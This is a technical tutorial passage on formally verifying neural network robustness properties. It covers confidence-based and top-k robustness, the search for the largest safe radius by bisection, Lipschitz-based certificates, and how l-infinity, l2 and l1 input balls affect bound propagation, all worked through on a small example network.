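The small network falls into the gap. With three classes, a margin of 0.77 guarantees 52% confidence, and the smallest margin on the diamond is only 0.5, yet the confidence in A never drops below 54.7%. A verifier can prove this by bounding the margin over each rival separately. The margins over B and C are at least 0.5 and 1.5, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5) + e^(−1.5)) = 0.547. The result is exact here because both margins are smallest at u = −1, and it needs only the bounds that the margin queries already supply. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) develops bounds that a convex solver can use directly.

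### Putting the formula into extra layers

Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025), in *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, define three properties that involve the network's confidence. Under *relaxed robustness*, a changed label counts as a violation only if the network's confidence in the new label reaches a threshold. Their version of *strong robustness* requires the label to stay the same and its confidence to stay above a threshold, if the confidence is high at the centre. *Smoothness* limits how far the confidence in the original label may rise or fall.

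The same network can satisfy one of these properties and fail another. In one of their examples, a network classifies a picture as a horse with 85.64% confidence, and a small change to the pixels makes it classify the picture as a deer with 24.13% confidence. No counterexample in that ball reaches 80%, so the network fails ordinary robustness but passes relaxed robustness at that threshold. In another, the label stays "ship" for every change in the ball, but its confidence drops from 96.17% to 22.21%, so ordinary robustness holds and strong robustness fails. The small network on the square resembles the horse example, since B wins at (1, 1) with only 62% confidence, its highest anywhere on the square.

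Afzal, Akshay and Gupta write all such properties in one small grammar, which allows any combination of linear inequalities on the logits using "and", "or" and "not". A later version of the work, *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025), adds direct statements about confidence to the grammar and translates them into linear inequalities using the two bounds from the previous subsection.

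The leading verifiers work best when the output condition is a list joined by "and" or by "or". The method therefore encodes the formula in a few extra layers, a variant of the canonical form. If each inequality is written as e_i ≤ 0, the sum of the ReLU(e_i) is zero when they all hold and positive when any fails, so one layer is enough for an "and" or an "or" of any length. Nesting them is harder because a true "and" produces zero while a true "or" produces a positive number. Subtracting the value from a constant flips it so that the next layer can use it. The method adds at most as many layers as the depth of nesting, and the number of added neurons grows in proportion to the length of the formula.

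The flip relies on a small tolerance η (unrelated to the η in the table above). Any proof about the extended network also holds for the original, but a counterexample may violate the inequalities it should satisfy by up to 2η. The experiments used η = 0.0001, which allows an error of up to 0.0002, and Afzal and colleagues saw no counterexample with such an error.

The softmax approximation can cause a bigger problem. With ten classes and a threshold of 80%, the verifier looks for a wrong class whose logit is at least log 4 ≈ 1.39 above every other, but such a class may have a confidence of only 31%. Running the network on the counterexample gives the true confidence, but if that is below 80%, we still don't know whether another input gives a wrong class 80% confidence.

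The experiments cover 8,870 benchmarks, with networks ranging from 512 ReLUs to 138 million parameters. The four datasets contain only 458 pairs of a network and a property file, so the benchmarks evidently reuse these pairs with different properties and thresholds. On handwritten digits, the extra layers let alpha-beta-CROWN solve more benchmarks than Marabou, a verifier that accepts such formulas directly as constraints. Marabou also did better with the extra layers than with the direct encoding.

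Raising the threshold in relaxed robustness usually made queries easier. On the digits, no query timed out at thresholds of 80% or more. Of 18 queries about a large ImageNet classifier, 11 timed out at every threshold, but the only one with a counterexample to ordinary robustness timed out at 60% and was proved at 90%. The exception was the traffic-sign networks, where the verifier found counterexamples for 42 of 45 queries at every threshold, including 98%. One network classified an 80 km/h sign as 120 km/h with 99.99% confidence, so ignoring low-confidence mistakes would not have excluded this error.

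### Letting the top classes change places

Sometimes more than one label is acceptable. A satellite image may show both a highway and a pasture, and mistaking a leopard for a jaguar is a mild error. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, start with *top-k robustness*, which requires the set of the k classes with the largest logits to stay the same throughout the ball, though the order within the set may change.

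On the square, the small network fails ordinary robustness but passes this test for k = 2, because C always comes last and the top two are always A and B. In general, the query needs k(K − k) margins, one for each pair of a class in the top k and a class outside it. That is 16 margins for the top two of ten classes and 4,975 for the top five of 1,000.

However, top-k robustness is not weaker than ordinary robustness. If the first class is far ahead while the second and third are nearly tied, a small change to the input can alter the set of top two classes without changing the top class. Leino and Fredrikson therefore define *relaxed top-K robustness* (their K is the largest set size allowed, not the number of classes), which requires the set of top k classes to stay unchanged for at least one k from 1 to K. *Affinity robustness* also requires that set to lie within a group of classes that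 an expert has declared similar. Ordinary robustness implies both properties, because they can be satisfied with k = 1.

A weaker property should hold more often, but it can still be harder to prove. Afzal and colleagues tested all of these with K = 2 on digits and small photographs:

| Property | Proved | Counterexample | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robustness | 71.65% | 15.7% | 12.66% |
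| Top-2 | 54.49% | 13.39% | 32.12% |
| Relaxed top-2 | 58.48% | 9.37% | 32.15% |
| Affinity | 58.99% | 11.39% | 29.62% |

Whenever ordinary robustness is proved, relaxed top-2 robustness also holds. The verifier therefore failed to prove a true property in at least 13% of the relaxed queries. Running the ordinary query first would have avoided these failures.

Part of the difficulty is that the definition puts "for every input" before "there is some k", so k may differ from one input to the next. A violation must therefore break the condition for both k = 1 and k = 2 at the same input, which gives an "and" of two long "or"s. If a single k has to serve the whole ball, a verifier can try k = 1 and then k = 2, and each attempt involves only ordinary margins. This stricter version is also more useful in practice because it gives the user one fixed set of labels to rely on.

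Leino and Fredrikson's own construction uses a single k for the whole ball. It trains a network to satisfy the property, then certifies the property from Lipschitz constants with little more computation than running the network takes, but it abstains on inputs it can't certify.

### Comparing two runs

Checking monotonicity means comparing two runs of the network, one on a larger input. Dvijotham and colleagues write this as an ordinary query by fixing one input x̂, taking every x with x ≥ x̂ in each coordinate as the input set, and requiring f(x) ≥ f(x̂). Since f(x̂) is a constant, the query takes no more computation than bounding a single output.

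Such a query checks monotonicity from only one starting point, x̂. Logit B of the small network passes from (0, 0), because u can only grow from there and B = 2u when u is positive. It fails from (−1, 0), because B falls from 1 to 0 on the way to (0, 0). Proving monotonicity everywhere means letting x̂ vary too, which takes two copies of the network, with twice as many inputs and ReLUs.

Logit A is monotone, so it is a good test of how much work the second copy adds. Let u and u′ be the sums of the inputs in the two copies, with u′ ≥ u and both between −2 and 2. The objective is ReLU(u′) − ReLU(u), and its minimum is 0. The triangle relaxation gives −1, because at u = u′ = 0 it allows the first copy's ReLU to output 1 and the second copy's to output 0. Splitting on the signs of u and u′ fixes this but creates four cases, compared with two for a single copy, though the condition u′ ≥ u rules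 out one of the four. In the worst case, duplicating a network squares the number of cases. A verifier that requires a positive bound will also never finish, because the minimum is exactly 0.

*Global robustness* belongs to the same family. It applies a robustness condition to pairs of nearby inputs anywhere in the input space. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calls such properties relational and notes that local robustness around one input cannot express them.

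Even a tiny network can be hard to verify. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) studied a controller with six inputs and eleven hidden neurons. It outputs a steering command, so it has no classes or margins. They wanted to prove Lipschitz robustness around each training point. Marabou could not evaluate a network twice in one query, so they duplicated the network by hand. They also had to drop the input distance from the formula and bound the output change by a constant, which turns the property into standard robustness. In several settings, the queries timed out before the verifier had finished 100 training points.

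The second copy was a workaround, because f(x̂) is a constant around a fixed training point and can be computed beforehand, as Afzal and colleagues do for smoothness. The fixed limit also weakens the result. Lipschitz robustness would allow a change of at most Lε, but Kessler and colleagues used L/ε, which is 10,000 times larger at a radius ε of 0.01.

### Curved objectives

So far every objective has been linear in the outputs, or a logical combination of linear pieces. *Verification of Non-linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) gives three nonlinear examples. The first limits the expected seriousness of a mistake, Σ d(i, j)P(j), where i is the correct class, P(j) is the probability of class j and d(i, j) measures how bad it is to confuse the two. The second requires that a network predicting the motion of a damped pendulum never predict an increase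 in the pendulum's energy. The third concerns a program that adds up handwritten digits, where only the error in the total matters.

Their method relaxes the objective as well as the ReLUs. It needs a procedure that encloses the curved objective in a convex set, given the ranges of the inputs and outputs. The verifier then solves one convex problem, whose size is proportional to that of the network. The verifier is incomplete because the enclosure may be too loose to prove a property that holds.

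The pendulum shows where the looseness comes from. Its energy is mgh + ½ml²ω², where m is the mass, g the gravitational acceleration, h the height, l the length and ω the angular velocity. To show that the energy after a step is no higher than before, the verifier needs an upper bound on the new ω². If ω lies between −1 and 2, the tightest linear upper bound is the line joining the ends of the curve, ω² ≤ ω + 2. The gap is largest at ω = 0.5, where the line is at 2.5 and the curve is at 0.25. The largest gap is always a quarter of the squared width of the range, so halving the range divides the gap by four. Splitting the ReLUs reduces this gap only if it also narrows the range of ω.

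Some algebra removes the softmax fraction from a limit on the expected seriousness of a mistake. Requiring Σ d(i, j)P(j) ≤ θ is the same as requiring Σ (d(i, j) − θ)e^(y_j) ≤ 0, where y_j is the logit of class j. The verifier can then bound each exponential separately over the range of its logit. This loosens the result, as bounding logits A and B separately does.

### One loss in place of K − 1 margins

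The *cross-entropy loss*, which most classifiers minimise during training, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. In terms of the margins it is

loss = log(1 + Σ e^(−m_j)).

If the loss stays below log 2 ≈ 0.693 throughout the input set, the correct class always has more than half of the probability, so the network predicts it. One query then replaces all K − 1 margin queries. On the diamond, the small network's worst loss is 0.604, so a single bound on the loss is enough to certify A.

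The query requires more than a stable label. If all nine margins in a ten-class network equal 1, the label is safe, but the loss is 1.46. Only a loss above log K, which is 2.30 for ten classes, shows that the label is wrong. A loss between log 2 and log K doesn't show whether the label is right or wrong. This range is wider for networks with more classes, where replacing the separate queries would save the most.

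The loss is also harder to compute with, because it is a convex function of the margins and the verifier needs its maximum, which is harder to find than its minimum. The verifier can replace each e^(−m_j) with a straight line above the curve. The sum of these lines is a single linear objective that it can bound in one backward pass, and the proof succeeds if the bound is below 1. To draw the lines, however, the verifier first needs a range for every margin, so it still has to compute quick bounds for all K − 1 rivals. It saves computation in the slower steps that follow.

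Those quickly computed ranges can determine whether the proof succeeds. On the diamond, A − B lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and using that range bounds the sum by 0.83, which proves the property. Interval arithmetic gives the wider range −0.5 to 1.5, which makes the line higher. The bound on the sum then rises to 1.16, and the proof fails. The separate margin queries need no such lines, and the triangle relaxation proves both.

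Multiplying all the logits by a constant s before computing the loss reduces the first problem. The predicted label stays the same, and the loss is now below log 2 whenever every margin is above log(K − 1)/s. For ten classes and s = 10, this threshold is 0.22 instead of 2.20. But the exponentials also become steeper, so the straight lines fit them less well.

Verifiers seldom use this objective. Afzal and colleagues cite one example, a 2020 paper by Naik and Nuzzo on robustness contracts, which combines logical search with convex programming instead of using bound propagation.

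## How does asking for the largest safe radius differ from asking for the worst margin?

So far, we have fixed the input set and had the verifier search it for the worst output. We can instead leave the radius open and look for the largest ball around an input on which the property still holds. This suits users who don't know in advance how large a change the network must tolerate, and it gives each input its own largest safe radius.

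### Exchanging the objective and the constraint

Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, set the two problems side by side. For a centre x̂ and one rival class, they amount to

minimise margin(x) subject to ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ r

minimise ‖x − x̂‖ subject to margin(x) ≤ 0.

The worst margin is measured in logits, while the largest safe radius is measured in units of the input. The *safe radius* equals the *minimum adversarial distance*, which is the distance from the centre to the nearest input that the network misclassifies, counting ties as misclassified. Every ball with a smaller radius is therefore free of counterexamples. If there are several rival classes, the one with the counterexample nearest to the centre determines the radius.

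For the small network, with the input set centred at (0, 0), B ties with A when |u| = 1.5, and C ties with A when u = −2.5. The largest |u| within radius r is 2r on the square, 1.414r on the disc and r on the diamond.

| Input set | Worst A − B at radius r | Distance to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity ball (square) | 1.5 − 2r | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| l2 ball (disc) | 1.5 − 1.414r | 1.06 | 1.77 |
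| l1 ball (diamond) | 1.5 − r | 1.5 | 2.5 |

B is nearer in all three norms, so the safe radii are 0.75, 1.06 and 1.5. The worst margin is positive exactly when r is below the safe radius. A single worst margin tells us less than the safe radius, though. The worst margin of −0.5 on the square of radius 1 shows that the safe radius is at most 1 but not that it is 0.75.

The three safe radii describe the same network, the same centre and the same decision boundary, so 1.5 does not mean "twice as robust" as 0.75. Radii in different norms can't even be used to rank two networks. Suppose a second network has the margin 1 − |x1|. Its safe radius is 1 in every norm. It beats the small network in the l-infinity norm (1 against 0.75) and loses in the l1 norm (1 against 1.5). The numbers also drift apart as inputs are added. If u were the sum of the 784 pixels of a small image, the distance to |u|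 = 1.5 would be 0.0019 in the l-infinity norm, 0.054 in l2 and still 1.5 in l1. (A later section deals with converting a radius from one norm to another.)

### Finding the radius by bisection

A verifier that only handles fixed radii can still find the largest safe radius, because the correct answer changes only once as the radius grows, from "holds" to "fails". If r is smaller than R, the ball of radius r lies inside the ball of radius R with the same centre, so a certificate for R also covers r, and a counterexample within r also refutes R.

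Bisection keeps one radius that the verifier has proved and one that a counterexample has refuted. It queries the midpoint, and the answer replaces one of the two ends. Each query halves the gap, so going from a gap of w to a precision of δ takes log₂(w/δ) queries, rounded up. With a first gap of 2 and a precision of 0.001, that makes 11. These are the first six on the disc:

| Radius | Worst A − B | Result | Safe radius lies between |
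|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.086 | Holds | 1 and 2 |
| 1.5 | −0.621 | Fails | 1 and 1.5 |
| 1.25 | −0.268 | Fails | 1 and 1.25 |
| 1.125 | −0.091 | Fails | 1 and 1.125 |
| 1.0625 | −0.003 | Fails | 1 and 1.0625 |
| 1.03125 | 0.042 | Holds | 1.03125 and 1.0625 |

If no failing radius is known at the start, the search can double the radius until a query fails. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) begins its search this way, with a radius of 0.01. On the square, the eighth query would fail, so the largest safe radius would lie between 0.64 and 1.28.

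The worst margin approaches zero as the search nears the largest safe radius, so the last queries are the hardest. At radius 1.03125, a lower bound on the margin that is only 0.05 too low cannot prove the radius safe. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, note that running times tend to become prohibitive near the largest safe radius. Each extra digit of precision adds only three or four queries, but these can take longer than all the earlier ones combined.

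### What the search costs in practice

Bisection also takes more queries when the verifier can't answer some of them. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, searched a grid of 200 l-infinity radii, from 0.001 to 0.399, for 12 classifiers of handwritten digits. Bisection should need at most 8 queries per image, but it took 12.68 on average and 74 in the worst case, because a query that times out or runs out of memory doesn't show whether to try a larger or smaller radius next. The search used an average of 10,162 seconds of processor time per image, or nearly three hours. Running two queries in parallel cut the average waiting time from 9,781 seconds to 6,717 but raised the average processor time to 12,750 seconds.

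The safe radii of a set of test images determine the certified accuracy at every radius. Two networks with the same certified accuracy at radius 0.01 may have very different certified accuracies at 0.02. In a statistical test, the radii for 11 of the 12 classifiers were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. In such a distribution, most images have modest radii and a few have very large ones.

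With an incomplete verifier, bisection finds a radius that the verifier can certify, which may be well below the largest safe radius. For the small network on the square, interval arithmetic on the merged margin gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 4r, so it certifies radii below 0.375. The triangle relaxation gives 1.5 − 2r, so it certifies radii up to the true limit of 0.75. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) therefore defines the certified radius relative to a verification method. It searches between 10⁻¹² and 100 with 12 bisection steps on the logarithm of the radius, which locates the certified radius to within 0.8%.

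### Minimising the distance directly

A solver can also treat the distance as the objective from the start. A mixed-integer program gives each unstable ReLU a binary variable for its phase, and the rest of the problem is linear. Switching from the worst margin to the largest safe radius only requires moving the margin into the constraints and the distance into the objective. Branch and bound needs a slightly larger change, because the first counterexample no longer ends the search. The solver records that counterexample's distance and discards every subproblem that cannot contain a closer one.

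Strong and colleagues compared both approaches with bisection, allowing two hours per search:

| Method | Digit classifiers, solved of 200 | Aircraft networks, solved of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program (MIPVerify) | 61 | 138 |
| Bisection (Marabou) | 29 | 123 |
| Branch and bound on the distance (modified Marabou) | 14 | 174 |

The modified Marabou did better than bisection on the aircraft networks, where each search changed only one of the five inputs, but worse on the digits, where all 784 pixels could change. For the digits, the radius was also capped at 0.05. A cap is useful in any such search because the relaxation starts out much looser on a ball far larger than the safe radius than on one close to it. Finding a separate radius for each input is informative because the radii can differ widely. Among the solved images, one network misclassified one after a change of 0.001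 per pixel, but another only after a change of 0.048.

### Reusing work from one radius to the next

Bisection sends the verifier a series of very similar queries, and most verifiers start each one from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses results from earlier queries. During branch and bound, the verifier often proves that some combination of ReLU phases contains no counterexample. The method stores that combination as a *conflict*, so later searches can skip it.

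A conflict remains valid when the radius shrinks, because removing inputs from the ball cannot create a counterexample, but it may become invalid when the radius grows. In the small network's query against C on the square of radius 1, A − C is at least 0.5 wherever u is negative, so "the first ReLU is off" is a conflict. It still holds at radius 0.5. At radius 1.5, u can reach −3, where C's logit exceeds A's by 0.5, so reusing the conflict would exclude a real counterexample and produce a false proof. Since bisection both raises and lowers the radius, each query reuses conflicts only from earlier queries with larger radii.

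The method adds a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all be met. After each split, the SAT solver compares the phases chosen so far with the stored conflicts, and either rules out the current part or deduces the phases of more ReLUs. The search also lowers the upper end of its range to the counterexample's distance from the centre, while plain bisection lowers it only to the radius queried. If the disc query at radius 1.5 returned (0.8, 0.75), the upper end would drop to 1.097 instead of 1.5.

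Elsaleh and colleagues tested this in Marabou on 1,000 digit images, with a precision of 0.001. The average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speed-up, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185. The gain is useful, but more than 80% of the images remained unsolved with or without it. On average, a search recorded 107 conflicts, and inherited conflicts pruned a part or fixed a phase only about eight times per search.

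The order of the search may explain some of this. After the verifier proves a radius safe, bisection never tries a smaller one, so the conflicts from that proof are no longer useful. Later queries can reuse conflicts only from queries that found a counterexample or timed out. When Elsaleh and colleagues applied the method to splitting input sets instead, every part could reuse conflicts from the larger set it came from, and the speed-up was 1.92 times.

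Bosman, Liu and colleagues reuse the search tree of a mixed-integer solver when the radius changes. If the radius shrinks, the old bounds remain valid but may be loose. If it grows, the solver may have to reopen parts of the tree that it had ruled out. They report shorter running times in most cases, but they used an open-source solver that nobody has compared with the leading verifiers.

### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant

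The margin at the centre is much easier to compute than the safe radius but does not determine it, because the radius also depends on how fast the margin can fall as the input moves away from the centre. Multiplying all the logits of the small network by 10 raises A − B at the centre from 1.5 to 15 and leaves every safe radius unchanged. In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe a photograph at which ResNet-56, a standard image classifier, has a margin of 10.2 that falls to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07.

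A *Lipschitz constant* of a function is a limit on how much the function can change per unit of distance. It is the same inequality as in Lipschitz robustness, except that here it must hold between any two inputs. If L_j is a Lipschitz constant of the margin m_j over rival j, then

m_j(x) ≥ m_j(x̂) − L_j‖x − x̂‖.

The right-hand side is positive as long as ‖x − x̂‖ is below m_j(x̂)/L_j. The smallest of these ratios over all rivals is therefore a lower bound on the safe radius, as Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) show in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*. The rival with the smallest margin does not always have the smallest ratio. For example, a margin of 5 that can fall by 10 per unit of distance guarantees a radius of 0.5, while a margin of 1.5 that can fall by 2 per unit guarantees 0.75.

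In the l-infinity norm, u changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, so A − B = 1.5 − |u| has the constant 2. The certified radius is 1.5/2 = 0.75, which is exact. Looser constants give smaller radii:

| Limit on the change in A − B | Value | Certified l-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|
| Exact constant of the difference | 2 | 0.75 |
| Product of the layers' constants, after merging A and B | 4 | 0.375 |
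| Constant of A plus constant of B | 2 + 4 = 6 | 0.25 |
| Twice the largest constant of any logit | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0.1875 |

Adding the constants of A and B loses precision for the same reason that bounding the two logits separately does. The last row uses one constant for the whole list of logits, as *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) does. One constant is easier to control in training, but it treats A as if it could change as fast as B.

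Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is hard for large networks, so methods compute an upper bound instead. The product of the layers' constants is the bound that takes the least computation. Fazlyab and colleagues tighten it by using the fact that a ReLU never decreases. In effect, they write ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2 and combine the linear halves exactly across the layers. In A − B the linear halves cancel, and the remaining halves contribute at most half of the old product, or 2. This bound recovers the radius of 0.75.

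Even an exact Lipschitz constant can underestimate the safe radius, because it reflects the steepest place anywhere in the input space. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses *anchored* constants, which only compare the centre with other inputs. For tanh, the ordinary constant is 1, but the constant anchored at 2 is below 0.582. The paper also bounds the curvature, or how fast the slope changes, which gives larger radii when the curvature is small. This requires a smooth activation, which rules out ReLU.

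### Networks built around the certificate

This formula seldom gives a useful radius for a standard network, because standard training does nothing to keep its Lipschitz constant low. Most work therefore builds *1-Lipschitz networks*, whose constant is at most 1 by design. A network is 1-Lipschitz in the l2 norm if no layer increases the distance between two inputs. ReLUs already satisfy this condition, and a weight matrix does if its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector, is at most 1. Some methods compute each matrix from unrestricted parameters, using a formula that always keeps the matrix within this limit. Others add a penalty during training, which brings the matrices close to the limit but doesn't guarantee that they meet it.

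Brau and colleagues certify an l2 radius of about 0.24 for a 1-Lipschitz network on the same photograph where ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2. Their formula divides the margin by √2 times the network's Lipschitz constant, so a margin of only about 0.34 is enough. The certificate takes a single run of the network, whereas bisection can take hours. But the network must be designed for the purpose and must learn large margins, so training penalises any margin below √2 times the target radius. In one study that the tutorial cites, doubling the training set added only about 5% to certified accuracy on small photographs.

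Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the usual design for images. Standard attention, the operation that lets transformers combine distant parts of an input, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

The software can also be wrong. The common power method approaches a matrix's largest singular value from below, so stopping it early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues also describe an audit that found exploitable errors in a published certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of digit images at radius 1.58, although attacks found counterexamples within that distance.

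## How do l-infinity, l2 and l1 balls change the computation?

Bound propagation ends by minimising a linear function a · x + c over the input set. A short formula gives the minimum for each of the three balls. Most of the difference between the norms comes from earlier steps, where the verifier bounds the hidden neurons and relaxes the ReLUs.

### Minimising a linear function over a ball

Write each input in the ball as x = x̂ + d, where x̂ is the centre and d is the change. Then

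a · x + c = (a · x̂ + c) + a · d.

The part in brackets is fixed, so we only need to know how negative a · d can become when the length of d is at most r. Hölder's inequality, which Wang and colleagues use for this step, gives the answer: |a · d| is at most ‖a‖_q ‖d‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Some d always attains this limit, so the minimum over the ball is

a · x̂ + c − r‖a‖_q.

The norm ‖a‖_q is the *dual norm* of the one that defines the ball. The table gives the three cases, with a = (4, −3) as an example.

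| Ball | Dual norm of a | Change that attains the minimum | For a = (4, −3) | Drop from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | Sum of the \|a_i\| | Every input moves by r, against the sign of its coefficient | (−r, r) | 7r |
| l2 | Square root of the sum of the a_i² | A step of length r in the direction −a | (−0.8r, 0.6r) | 5r |
| l1 | Largest \|a_i\| | Only the input with the largest coefficient moves | (−r, 0) | 4r |

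In the small network, u = x1 + x2 has coefficients (1, 1). The largest values of u on the square, the disc and the diamond are the dual norms of these coefficients, which are 2, 1.414 and 1. For a sum of 784 pixels, the dual norms are 784, 28 and 1, which is why the three safe radii for that sum in the previous section were so far apart.

### Other sets, and the limits on pixel values

The same last step works for any set on which we can minimise a linear function. On a box that allows each input its own change r_i, the drop is the sum of the r_i|a_i|. On an ellipsoid, the set of points x̂ + Mz with ‖z‖₂ ≤ 1, it is ‖Mᵀa‖₂. On a polytope, the minimum is at a corner, and we can find it with a linear program. The set need not be convex, because a linear function has the same minimum on a set and on its convex hull. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira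 and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) uses this fact for changes to a few pixels, which the next section covers.

Pixels also have a valid range, usually 0 to 1, and part of the ball may lie outside it. An l-infinity ball cut by this range is still a box. For an l1 ball, the verifier changes the pixel with the largest coefficient until it reaches its limit, then moves to the next largest, until it has used up the total change allowed. For an l2 ball, the changes stay proportional to the coefficients, except that a pixel stops at its limit and the changes to the others grow until the l2 length of the total change is r. The verifier can find the scale of these changes by searching over a single number. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) uses versions of these rules for pixels with 256 possible values.

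Suppose the centre is (0.2, 0.5), the radius is 0.5 and a is again (4, −3). The first pixel should go down, but it can fall by only 0.2.

| Ball of radius 0.5 | Drop on the whole ball | Drop on the valid part |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| l2 | 2.5 | 2.17 |
| l1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

In the l1 case, the ball alone gives a drop of 2.0 and the pixel range alone gives 2.3, but imposing both constraints gives 1.7. A verifier that computes the two bounds separately and keeps the better one therefore gets 2.0 instead of 1.7.

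This loss can be severe in practice. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compared a stretched l1 ball with the same ball cut by the pixel range. With many pixels the two have almost the same volume, yet their verifier proved far more on the cut ball. When the radius allowed five or six pixels to change completely, the verifier proved more even on the full box than on the uncut ball, although the box has a much larger volume. The volume of an input set is therefore a poor guide to how well bound propagation will work on it.

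### The ranges of the hidden neurons

The input set also determines the limits L and U that the triangle relaxation needs for every hidden neuron. For a neuron in the first layer with weights w and constant b, the dual norm gives the exact range, from w · x̂ + b − r‖w‖_q to w · x̂ + b + r‖w‖_q. For deeper neurons, the verifier runs bound propagation once per limit and applies the same formula at the end of each run.

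A tool that accepts only boxes has to replace the ball with its bounding box. For the diamond of radius 1 that box is the square, so the range of u widens from [−1, 1] to [−2, 2]. The upper edges of the triangles become h1 ≤ 1 + u/2 and h2 ≤ 1 − u/2. They now sum to 2 instead of 1, so the bound on A − B falls from 0.5 to −0.5 and the verifier can no longer certify the property. Minimising over the diamond in the last step doesn't help, because u has cancelled and the bound no longer depends on the input. The exact minimum of A − B on the square is also −0.5, so the tool has in effect answered the query for the square.

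The bounding box fits much more loosely as the number of inputs grows. The corners of the box around an l2 ball of radius r are √n times r from the centre, where n is the number of inputs. For an image of 784 pixels, that is 28 times the radius.

### What exact ranges leave out

Dual norms determine the ranges, but the triangle relaxation can still be loose on a ball. The small network does not show this because everything in it depends on u. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the function −ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2). On all three balls of radius 1 around the origin, x1 and x2 each range from −1 to 1, so the triangle gives the same linear bound, −1 − (x1 + x2)/2. Only the last step, minimizing this bound over the ball, differs. The table compares the resulting minimum with the function's true minimum, for two inputs and for the same function extended to 100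 inputs.

| Ball of radius 1 | True minimum, 2 inputs | Triangle bound, 2 inputs | True minimum, 100 inputs | Triangle bound, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | −2 | −2 | −100 | −100 |
| l2 | −1.41 | −1.71 | −10 | −55 |
| l1 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −50.5 |

In an l-infinity ball, which is a box, the inputs vary independently, so all the ReLUs can be at their worst at once. In an l2 or l1 ball, a large change to one input leaves less room to change the others. The triangle relaxation does not account for this limit because it handles each ReLU separately, using only that ReLU's range.

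This loss adds to the limit on tightness that methods face, even on boxes, when they relax each ReLU separately. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds that such methods can give. For l2 and l1 balls, a relaxation that accounts for the ball's shape can recover some of the loss.

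### A relaxation for l1 balls and simplices

Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs*, built such a relaxation for l1 balls. They first rewrote the ball as a *simplex*, the set of all lists of non-negative numbers whose sum is at most 1. To do this, they split each input's change into an upward part and a downward part and divided both by r. For n inputs this gives 2n non-negative numbers, which sum to at most 1 because of the l1 limit.

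A simplex with m variables has only m + 1 corners, while a box has 2ᵐ. Because ReLU is convex, its value on a simplex never rises above the flat surface through its values at the corners. This surface gives the new upper bound, which adds only one inequality per neuron. Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, it describes the smallest convex set that contains the neuron's inputs and output, so no relaxation of a single neuron can be tighter. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* uses the corresponding relaxation for boxes, which also treats the neuron as a function of all its inputs. That relaxation has exponentially many inequalities, so a verifier has to add useful ones as it finds them rather than include them all.

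On the diamond, the triangle's upper bound on ReLU(x1) is (1 + x1)/2. The simplex bound is (1 + x1 − |x2|)/2, where the extra term accounts for the smaller range of x1 when |x2| is larger. At (0, 1), the triangle allows ReLU(x1) to be 0.5, while the simplex bound gives the correct value of 0. The simplex bounds on ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2) sum to at most 1 everywhere, so the minimum in the table above is −1, which is exact.

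For deeper layers, Singh and colleagues use the fact that the hidden values are non-negative and their sum is a convex function of the layer's input. A convex function on a simplex is largest at a corner, so the method evaluates the layer at every corner and takes the largest sum. Dividing the hidden values by this largest sum puts them in a simplex again for the next layer. In the small network, h1 + h2 is 1 at all four corners of the diamond, so it is at most 1 everywhere on the diamond, and A − B ≥ 0.5 follows without any triangle.

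The full method keeps both upper bounds for each neuron and mixes them with a weight that it tunes, much as α-CROWN tunes its slopes. One pass takes about twice as much computation as a CROWN pass. Singh and colleagues compared it with a tuned triangle method, giving both methods the same ranges for hidden neurons and about 0.05 seconds per image. The l1 radii were 0.35 for the digits, 0.2 for the largest photo network and 0.5 for the other photo networks.

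| Network | Correct under attack | Verified, triangle | Verified, simplex bound added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.2% | 31.0% | 44.6% |
| Photos, base network | 73.5% | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| Photos, deeper network | 69.8% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| Photos, largest network | 82.3% | 60.0% | 66.4% |

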